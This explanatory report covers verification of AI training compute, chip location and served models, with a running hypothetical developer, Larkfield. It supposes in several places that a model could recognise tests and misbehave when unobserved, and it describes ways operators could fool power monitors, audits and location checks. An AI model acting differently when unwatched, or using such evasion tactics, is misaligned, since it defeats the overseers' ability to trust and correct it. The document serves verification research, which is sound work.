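| Average utilisation | Computing done in 90 days | Unexplained operations | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 42% |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 54% |

A dishonest Larkfield would therefore claim that its chips ran inefficiently, because at 23 per cent utilisation the declared run would account for all their operations. Each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to about 7.8 × 10²³ operations. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, the verifier would need to know average utilisation to within about 1.3 points. The chips' maximum speed is also uncertain. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers but about twice as many on 8-bit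 numbers, and Larkfield might use 8-bit numbers for undeclared work.

The verifier can test a claim of inefficiency by rerunning part of the declared training on the same type of chip and timing it. Cankaya also suggests using recomputation to work out how hard the chips were working, since a verifier can infer details such as the batch size from rounding in the chips' results. A simulation of the hardware could then estimate how many tokens or training steps the chips should have produced, and the verifier could compare this with what they did produce. This would establish the chips' utilisation during declared jobs, but not what they were doing between jobs.

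Cankaya doesn't expect even accurate totals of computing use to be enough for a treaty. A rule might allow a model but ban its use in, say, covert influence campaigns, and the permitted and forbidden uses would take the same number of operations.

### Power meters

If Larkfield says its chips stood idle for the missing 38 days, a verifier can check that with electricity meters. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts when busy and 0.5 kilowatts when idle. The data centre would then draw about 15 megawatts during training and 5 megawatts while idle. A steady 15 megawatts over the 38 days would be hard to reconcile with idle chips. The verifier would need a meter on every supply line, including those from any generators on the site.

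A meter is less useful if Larkfield says the chips were busy answering customers, because the verifier then has to tell inference from training by the pattern of power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the cluster's power draw can rise and fall, often every few seconds. Inference consists of many separate requests, and its power use tends to follow the customers' working day.

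There is little evidence that a verifier could rely on this difference. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, who built an automated inspector from Anthropic's Claude. It used measurements of a machine's power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature to judge whether the machine was training or running a model, and how large the model was. It also reported its confidence and the signals that supported its conclusion. The demonstration suggests that the measurements contain useful information, but a treaty would need error rates for many types of chip and job. Cankaya lists resistance to deliberate deception as an open research question for such classifiers.

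An operator could deceive a power monitor in several ways. It could run filler calculations during pauses in training to smooth out the power draw, and it would have a legitimate reason to do so, because sudden swings of several megawatts strain the electricity supply. It could also choose a kind of training that looks like inference, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that scored well. For much of such a run, the chips really are doing inference.

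Verifiers also face a trade-off between detail and independence. A verifier can own the meter on the supply line, but that meter measures only the combined power use of all the chips. The more detailed measurements that Hausenloy and Li's inspector read come from inside the servers, where Larkfield's software might alter them.

### Memory challenges

A chip has to hold a model in memory to train it. A memory challenge uses this fact by sending a machine a timed query about what its memory contains.

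The strictest version tests whether a server has spare memory. The verifier fills the server's memory with random data, then asks for the data at randomly chosen locations and times the replies. If Larkfield had secretly kept a tenth of the memory for a hidden model, it would have had to put a tenth of the random data somewhere else. Fifty requests would then have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one for the missing data. Larkfield could still fetch that data, but the reply would take longer. According to Cankaya, reading local memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes 1,000 to 2,000, and even very fast solid-state drives take around 3,000. The data must be unpredictable, or the server could regenerate it from a short formula instead of storing it.

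Filling the memory also erases whatever was there. If network taps cover every link to the machines and the verifier has also filled their drives, any model in memory afterwards must have arrived over a tapped link or been started from scratch. This would make it harder for Larkfield to keep a hidden run going from one check to the next.

The check interrupts real work. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a pod (a self-contained group of up to a few hundred chips) would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives hours. In a less disruptive version, the work keeps running and Larkfield has to supply only pieces of data that it says are in memory, such as the weights of its declared model. This can show that the declared model is present, but it cannot rule out other data there.

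Timed memory checks are at an early stage. Researchers have run them on single devices, mostly with a probe very close to the memory. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. If such probes work, they might need only a small change to the network taps, but telling servers apart could require an expensive system with one probe per server. Cankaya therefore treats the checks as an optional addition to network taps.

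### Data centres that nobody declared

Meters and memory challenges are useless if the verifier doesn't know that the building exists. Very large data centres are hard to hide because they take many months to build and need substations, cooling equipment and often rows of backup generators, all visible in satellite images. Applications for building permits, grid connections and generators may include the site's intended power supply, from which an analyst can estimate how many chips the site could hold. Companies file these documents for reasons unrelated to AI verification, so the documents are more independent than a declaration written for the verifier. Under a treaty, though, the state that issued the permits might itself be cheating.

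This works much better for the largest sites than for a cluster like Larkfield's. At 72 chips per rack, 10,000 chips would need 139 racks, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse or a corner of a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. A satellite image of the roof also wouldn't show which chips were inside or whether anyone was using them.

The verifier could instead try to track the chips from the factory. Shavit's 2023 proposal relied on governments tracking chip sales, but the smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China shows how easily chips can end up somewhere the sales records don't show. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, someone relabels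 them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, the number in Larkfield's whole cluster. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

Investigators have also found evidence that chip users exposed by accident. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 NVIDIA B300 chips through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's caution that the operators could have routed traffic through China from chips elsewhere, and that the finding doesn't establish a breach of export rules. NVIDIA replied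 that smuggling was "a nonfactor", citing the small amounts in recent court cases, though court cases include only smuggling that someone detected.

A model's weights may also contain evidence of the hardware used. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports a method that the American researcher Will Depue published in November 2026. Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with pseudorandom numbers. Their arrangement depends partly on how many computing blocks the chip has, and traces of it can survive training. Depue searched about six trillion combinations of starting values and hardware for matches. With an NVIDIA B300 chip, Depue reproduced 445 complete rows of the starting weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, exact to the last bit. An older H100 did not produce the same result. In all, six models from four Chinese companies matched NVIDIA's Blackwell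 generation of chips, which the United States restricts from export to China. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware.

This is impressive evidence about hardware, especially because the developers presumably didn't know they were leaving it. But it only identifies the type of chip that generated the starting weights. It doesn't show how many chips trained the model or which country they were in, and a Chinese company might have rented chips abroad. The method also requires access to the weights, and a developer that knows about it could generate its starting weights on a different chip.

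### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A more direct way to check a chip's location is to test the chip itself. The leading proposal measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. A satellite navigation receiver would not work, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it with a key held in its hardware and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

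5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

If the signal travels by cable, the chip is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and every router adds some delay. The only physical way to send the signal faster is by radio or laser through air or space, where it travels about 50% faster, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

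Suppose Larkfield has sent chips to Johor in Malaysia, just across the water from a landmark server in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the server. A reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds by fibre, and about 13 by the fastest possible route, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan. If someone had moved the chips to Hainan and left a computer in Johor to answer for them, that computer would have to forward each nonce to Hainan and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the move.

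An operator can easily delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so added delay can only make a chip seem farther away. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one may come from a chip in Hainan or from one in Johor on a congested line. The verifier can repeat the check at quieter times and keep the fastest reply. If no reply is fast enough, it can send an inspector.

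Several landmark servers can narrow the area down, because the chip must lie within range of all of them, but it is still hard to show which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip was on the Vietnamese side, and ordinary network equipment could use up much of that time. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* includes a case study of Japan and China, which are also fairly close together.

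The signature may be the weakest part. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could leave the key on a computer in Malaysia and send the chip to China, and the computer would still send valid replies quickly. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests, but a verifier would need to recognise one chip among hundreds of thousands.

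The system would be fairly cheap to set up and run. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the world would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so operators might not need to install their own.

People can also check location through inspections or video walkthroughs. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes inspections as effective but too expensive for routine use. In a video walkthrough, the auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera. This takes less effort, but the operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Unlike visits, delay checks also let a verifier test every chip at once. If inspectors visit three warehouses on different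 days, the owner might show them the same chips each time.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA developed its own delay-based check in 2025. TRT World reported that the check would use the chips' confidential-computing features to let a customer estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs. The company had demonstrated the feature privately and planned to offer it as an optional update.

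It became part of Fleet Intelligence, a product that NVIDIA (2026) made generally available in May and presented mainly as a tool for running a data centre well. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent sends measurements of power, temperature, utilisation and faults to NVIDIA's cloud service and can use attestation to check a chip's firmware. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it does.

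NVIDIA's monitoring software was voluntary at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because a smuggler could decline to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA later required cloud companies in the region to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips.

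On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* explains that the rule applies to providers that specialise in AI computing, often called neoclouds. When the US Commerce Department audits these providers, they will use the software to show which chips they have and where the chips are. NVIDIA also said that it would visit customers' sites after delivery, and that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips.

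This could make it much harder for a neocloud to buy 5,000 chips and quietly pass 2,000 of them on, because the missing chips would not report. But the effect depends heavily on details that NVIDIA has not announced. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company did not give a start date or say how audits would establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that it disclosed no penalties for customers that fail to comply. If audits use a measured delay and a hardware signature, the result will be fairly independent of the customer, but if they rely only on an internet address reported by the agent, the customer could disguise it as easily as the owners of Lava's B300s could have.

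The rule also leaves NVIDIA as both the seller of the chips and the main source of evidence about where they went. Before the announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for suspected smuggling. He said NVIDIA had studied Megaspeed's sites and "counted every one" of the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A count by the seller is useful, but the seller has an interest in the result, and the count covers only the days on which it was done.

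### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of location check compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to install tracking technology and recognised some of their existing security practices as sufficient.

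Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By November, the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

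The strength of the resulting evidence will depend on which mechanism companies may choose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location signals from the chips. An attestation in this legal sense is a company's sworn statement, with no signature from the hardware, so it is a self-report with penalties for lying. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that location signals were the cheapest option. Infobae relays this finding from MIT Technology Review, which also considers signals the hardest to evade.

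The chip industry has argued that the technology is not ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups asked Congress to study its feasibility before legislating, and in March 2026 the association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in saying so, has nothing in writing, and got no confirmation from NVIDIA. Still, it is hard to maintain that location checks are infeasible when NVIDIA has decided to require them of its own customers.

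The complaint that location checks are untested is stronger. A demonstration with cooperative owners shows that the signals work, but a smuggler with physical possession of the chips would try to defeat them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that the draft law did not specify how to verify location if someone had compromised the trusted hardware, or what would happen to users who faked their signals.

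China objects for a different reason. Its cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors into Chinese systems, and NVIDIA denies that they could. A delay check needs no access to a customer's data, because the chip only has to sign a number and return it. But a Chinese customer can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else. Publishing the agent's source code helps only partly, because other software is also involved.

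The bill's supporters try to address this concern. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the law would prohibit kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring such mechanisms, so a manufacturer could still add one. Foster also plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This gives some support to foreign buyers who worry that location checks are a first step towards remote control. If they buy from Huawei instead, American location checks will cover fewer of the world's chips.

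### What location leaves open

A location check does not show what a chip is computing or who is using it. Larkfield's 10,000 chips could pass every location check at their declared address while training an undeclared model. The customer may also be in another country, since companies can rent chips abroad over the internet without importing anything. The Commerce Department introduced new rules on such remote access in November 2026, but enforcing them requires records of customers' identities rather than chip locations.

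Chips that are switched off can't reply. New chips may spend weeks in crates or warehouses, which is also when smugglers often divert them. An operator may also unplug faulty chips or keep spares. A verifier that gets no reply from a chip therefore can't tell whether it is broken, in storage, or running in a building with no outside connection. The verifier could require every chip to reply at least once a month and send inspectors to find those that don't, but someone could still move a chip to another country soon after it replied, weeks before its next reply was due.

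Even a small share of chips that fail to report matters, because Gloria Z estimates that 1 per cent of a 10,000-chip data centre, running at full speed, could reach the treaty threshold in about four months.

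## Linking test results to the system in use

In March, the outside laboratory sent Larkfield's model a set of harmful requests, and the model refused almost all of them. In June, a hospital reads the result while deciding whether to buy access. To conclude that the service will refuse such requests too, the hospital has to accept four premises:

1. The result came from a particular model, M, with particular settings.
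2. The service runs M with those settings.
3. The laboratory's requests resemble the ones the hospital will send.
4. M acts the same when nobody is testing it.

Attestation can support premises 1 and 2, because they concern the files and settings a machine has loaded. It has no bearing on premises 3 and 4, because the hardware would sign the same measurements whatever the hospital's staff asked, and whether or not M could tell a test from real work.

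Logs of real use help somewhat with premises 3 and 4. If Larkfield already serves other hospitals, the laboratory could compare its own requests with theirs, and might notice that it had never asked about drug doses. The logs could also show whether M responded to real patients' requests as it did to the laboratory's. OpenAI's researchers compared test results with logs from the company's coding tool in this way. But logs contain only the requests that people happened to send, and a model may infer that someone is monitoring its real work too. Logs are also evidence about M only if M produced them, so anyone relying on them has to establish premise 2 first.

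The settings matter as much as the weights. For Otsuka and colleagues, a model's identity lies in its weights and design, while an agent's identity also depends on its tools and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it). If Larkfield kept the tested weights but deleted an instruction to refuse questions about lethal doses, the hash of the weights would still match.

### When the service runs a different model

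In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one. The score was genuine, but developers who downloaded Llama 4 because of it did not get the model that earned it. Meta had called the entry experimental, which was easy to miss in a ranking. If LMArena had published a hash of the entry's weights, anyone could have compared it with a hash of the released files.

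The company that serves a model is often not the one that trained it, which creates another opportunity for substitution. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists lying about a model's identity among the threats from such companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 where the official service is expensive or unavailable. These resellers don't document where the answers come from. The study identified 17 of them, which had been used in 187 academic papers. Premise 1 may therefore be false for those papers, because a score attributed to GPT-5 could belong to another model.

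Between September and December 2025, researchers tested eight models on each of three popular resellers. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, although the reseller charged slightly more than OpenAI did.

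Zhang and colleagues tested fingerprinting on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which models were running. It wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, but the tests covered only three kinds of substitution. Two of the real resellers sold a GPT-5 that fingerprinting identified as a model with 9 billion parameters, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Such a small model could hardly score that well, so the fingerprint may have identified the wrong model, or the resellers may have mixed several.

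A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee the right settings either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to save money. Under one technique for getting round a model's refusals, the official version scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions about 0.67. A researcher who tested Gemini through a reseller would therefore have underestimated the risk from the official version.

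### Catching occasional substitution

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model can make this harder to detect by using it for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how unlikely that model would be to produce each response. Honest differences in settings, such as more randomness in word choice, shift this measure across the whole batch of responses. A substitute adds a few responses that remain unlikely after the auditor adjusts for the shift, and the test counts those.

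Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 apparently honest services, and the false alarm rate did not exceed 6.9 per cent on any of them. They then built mixtures in which another model answered a tenth of the requests. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B. The long responses, of up to 400 tokens, used each provider's default settings.

| Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
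|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The failure in the last row persisted with 400 requests. This gap is serious because a provider might well keep serving the previous release, and the laboratory's results for the new one might not apply to it. Services running copies rounded to four bits also passed nearly every audit of short responses.

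Even so, the test is a clear advance on two older ones, including the rank-based test from 2025. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected any of the 10 per cent substitutions they tried. The team adapted the older tests itself and works for the company that developed the new one, so an independent comparison would be useful. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use the test to check models such as GPT-5.

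Whether an alarm is false depends on what the audit is meant to check. One service openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 per cent of short-response audits and 99 per cent of long-response ones. Another audit method, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged 78 per cent of complete substitutions and only 8 per cent of slight changes in randomness, but also 61 per cent of changes in how much the model reasoned. Those last alarms are false if the aim is only to identify the model, but a hospital relying on the March result would want to know about them, because premise 2 covers settings too.

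A provider can also try to recognise the audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that detects well-known test questions, sends those to the genuine model and sends all other requests to the cheaper one. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary requests, as Mei and colleagues did, but they still see only the outputs.

### Running the test in a sealed environment

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the safety test itself inside a trusted execution environment. This suits a developer that won't hand over its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its questions. The procedure for Larkfield would be:

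1. The environment starts from publicly known software, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
2. Larkfield checks the attestation and sends in its encrypted weights. The laboratory does the same with its test.
3. The environment runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. It publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When Larkfield later serves customers, a new environment looks up that statement, hashes the weights it receives and stops if they don't match.
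5. Each response comes with a signed statement that ties it to the request, the model and the test result.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same hash, so they link the tested weights to the weights in use. The hospital wouldn't have to trust Larkfield's account of either. Keeping the questions secret also indirectly supports premise 3, because if Larkfield can't train its model on them, a good result is more likely to carry over to requests the model hasn't seen.

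Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights rounded to four bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer would take more than three and a half minutes. A graphics chip running the full-precision model produced 202 tokens a second.

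Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the gap came from running the model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using graphics chips with their own isolated mode could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five.

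The design also allows a shortcut that weakens the link between the test results and the deployed model. If the full model doesn't fit in the environment, Larkfield can have a quantized copy made inside it, with a signed statement that the copy came from the original. The laboratory then tests the copy while customers use the original. The statement proves where the copy came from, but not that the two behave alike. In the trial, the four-bit copy scored 51.4 per cent on general knowledge and the full-precision model 58.9 per cent, although they also differed in how much text they could take in. Larkfield could avoid this problem by serving customers the copy that the laboratory tested.

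### Proving that a filter ran

A safety test of the model doesn't show that a separate filter checked the hospital's own request. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that addresses this by producing a signed statement for each response. The system's developers put an agent called OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.1, inside a Nitro enclave with a choice of two filters. One used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the other checked facts through web searches.

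They then altered the filter's code, the signed statement or the response, and verification caught all 210 attempts. Running inside the enclave slowed the responses and the filter checks by 25 to 38 per cent, and producing each proof took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

In the trial, the Llama Guard filter caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content, so a response could be harmful and still carry a valid proof. A dishonest developer could also study the public filter and design an agent to get past it. Because the hardware doesn't measure the agent, the surrounding program has to stop the agent from running commands that would bypass the filter.

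The prototype is also vulnerable to model substitution. The enclave sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to other providers. The proof therefore covers the code that requested the safety check, but not the model that performed it. If a provider had replaced Llama Guard with a cheaper model, the proof would still have been valid. Running the filter model inside the enclave would extend the proof to the model, but would use more memory and slow responses.

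For claim B, that a filter ran on every request, the hospital could reject any response that arrived without a proof. Other customers might not do this, and someone seeking dangerous instructions would want an unfiltered answer. To check that no response left without a proof, a verifier would need a separate record of all responses, perhaps from a network tap, to compare with the proofs.

### How much a matching hash should change someone's mind

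Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Larkfield is serving a model other than M, and a 5 per cent chance that M would misbehave if its input suggested that nobody was watching. The numbers in this example are invented, except those from named studies.

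Larkfield's server now returns a valid attestation containing the March hash. If Larkfield is serving M, the chance of this is 99 per cent, allowing for an occasional fault. If it is serving another model, a match would require something like a stolen key or a flaw in the measurement, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The odds that Larkfield is serving another model start at 1 to 9, and become:

1/9 × (0.001 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 1/8,900

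The probability has fallen from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

The same match says nothing about whether M would misbehave unobserved. Larkfield took the March hash from M, so the server's copy of M will match it whatever M's hidden tendencies are. As long as those tendencies don't affect Larkfield's decision to substitute another model, the chance of a match is about 89 per cent either way:

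1/19 × (0.89 ÷ 0.89) = 1/19

The probability remains 5 per cent.

The hospital should still feel somewhat safer about the service as a whole. If a substitute would have had a 20 per cent chance of misbehaving unobserved, the overall risk before the match was 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5 per cent. The match reduces this to 5 per cent by removing the extra risk from a substitute, but the laboratory's uncertainty about M remains.

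The next table compares the match with two other pieces of evidence, each taken alone. The fingerprint row uses the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured. For the behavioural test, M has a 95 per cent chance of a clean result if it would behave well unobserved. If it wouldn't, the chance is still 80 per cent, because M would usually recognise the test.

| Evidence | Larkfield serves another model | M would misbehave unobserved |
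|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| Matching hash | 0.01% | 5% |
| Passed fingerprint test | 0.6% | 5% |
| Clean behavioural test in March | 10% | 4.2% |

A fingerprint test therefore gives quite persuasive evidence of whether a provider has replaced the model completely, but weaker evidence of occasional substitution. If the hospital suspected that the previous release answered a tenth of the requests, passing one of Mei and colleagues' short-response audits would lower that suspicion only from 10 to about 7 per cent.

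Clean logs of real use could be stronger evidence than the March test about whether M misbehaves unobserved. Suppose a month of logs has a 98 per cent chance of being clean if M behaves well, and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. Clean logs would reduce the probability that M misbehaves unobserved from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. The hospital could make this calculation only after the hash match had given it good reason to think that M produced the logs.

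### Two signatures from one key

Larkfield might offer a second attestation of the same server to strengthen its case, but this would give the hospital little extra evidence if the same fault could falsify both. Suppose each attestation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely matching, and nine-tenths of that chance comes from the possibility that someone has compromised the vendor's signing key. A single compromised key could falsify both attestations, so the chance that both are false is about 9 in 10,000, rather than the one in a million it would be if their errors were independent.

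The prototypes in Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail both used Amazon's Nitro system, so both depended on Amazon to measure the software and protect the keys. A hospital with an attested audit and a proof that the filter ran would have evidence for two different claims, but one failure at Amazon could undermine both.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on hardware from several vendors, so that people can later decide which to trust. This weakens secrecy, because Larkfield's weights and the laboratory's questions would be inside every vendor's environment, and a single compromised environment could leak them. Different vendors' keys also don't make the checks fully independent if the vendors' hardware all runs the same faulty program, such as one that hashes the weights before a later step quantizes them.

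A weaker check of a different kind can add more evidence than a second attestation. With the numbers above, a second attestation from the same vendor divides the odds of substitution by only about 1.1, while passing the fingerprint test would divide them by about 19 if its errors were independent of the attestation's. They might not be, because a provider able to steal a key could probably also recognise the fingerprinting questions and send them to M. Recomputing requests chosen at random from recorded traffic would be harder to evade.

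## Use in audits, law and international agreements

The hospital can ask Larkfield for an attested audit or a sample of its recorded traffic, but Larkfield can refuse. Whether anyone can compel it to provide them depends on laws, contracts and, between states, treaties. So far these rely mostly on developers' statements and on tests. Where they require records, the company being examined usually keeps them.

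### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Suppose the hospital buys a system, built on Larkfield's model, that helps decide which emergency patients to see first. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its working life. Article 19 requires the system's supplier to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the hospital to do the same. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

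A regulator can demand the supplier's logs if it gives its reasons. But these articles don't require anyone to sign the logs, chain them or give an outsider a copy, so the regulator would have little way to detect a careful alteration. The logs may also lack the most important evidence for claim A, that Larkfield serves the model the laboratory tested. The supplier can record what it sent to Larkfield and what came back, but the evidence of which model answered is on Larkfield's servers.

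Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its broader powers over general-purpose models like Larkfield's. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model through a programming interface or with access to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover only the records that the developer has kept.

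The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those presumed to pose a systemic risk, including any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to report crossing this threshold, so a regulator that doubted the developer's figure would need some form of compute accounting. Ansari points out that the European threshold, a similar American one that has since been revoked, and Britain's emerging code of practice all leave out the computing a model uses after training. A capability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model used more computing on each answer, for example by making many attempts. The developer would then stay below the threshold without hiding anything.

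New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on developers' own statements. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, may also let companies use sworn statements to show where their chips are.

In September 2026, six American companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But an auditor could be a team with years of full access or one with a few weeks' use of the public interface. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reposted CNBC report, notes that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

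A lawsuit can bring out records that no voluntary agreement covers, because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case may bring out relevant logs and messages, but only long after the events. Companies that expect lawsuits may also decide to keep fewer records.

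### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Much also depends on procedures that a test of the model does not reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alerts.

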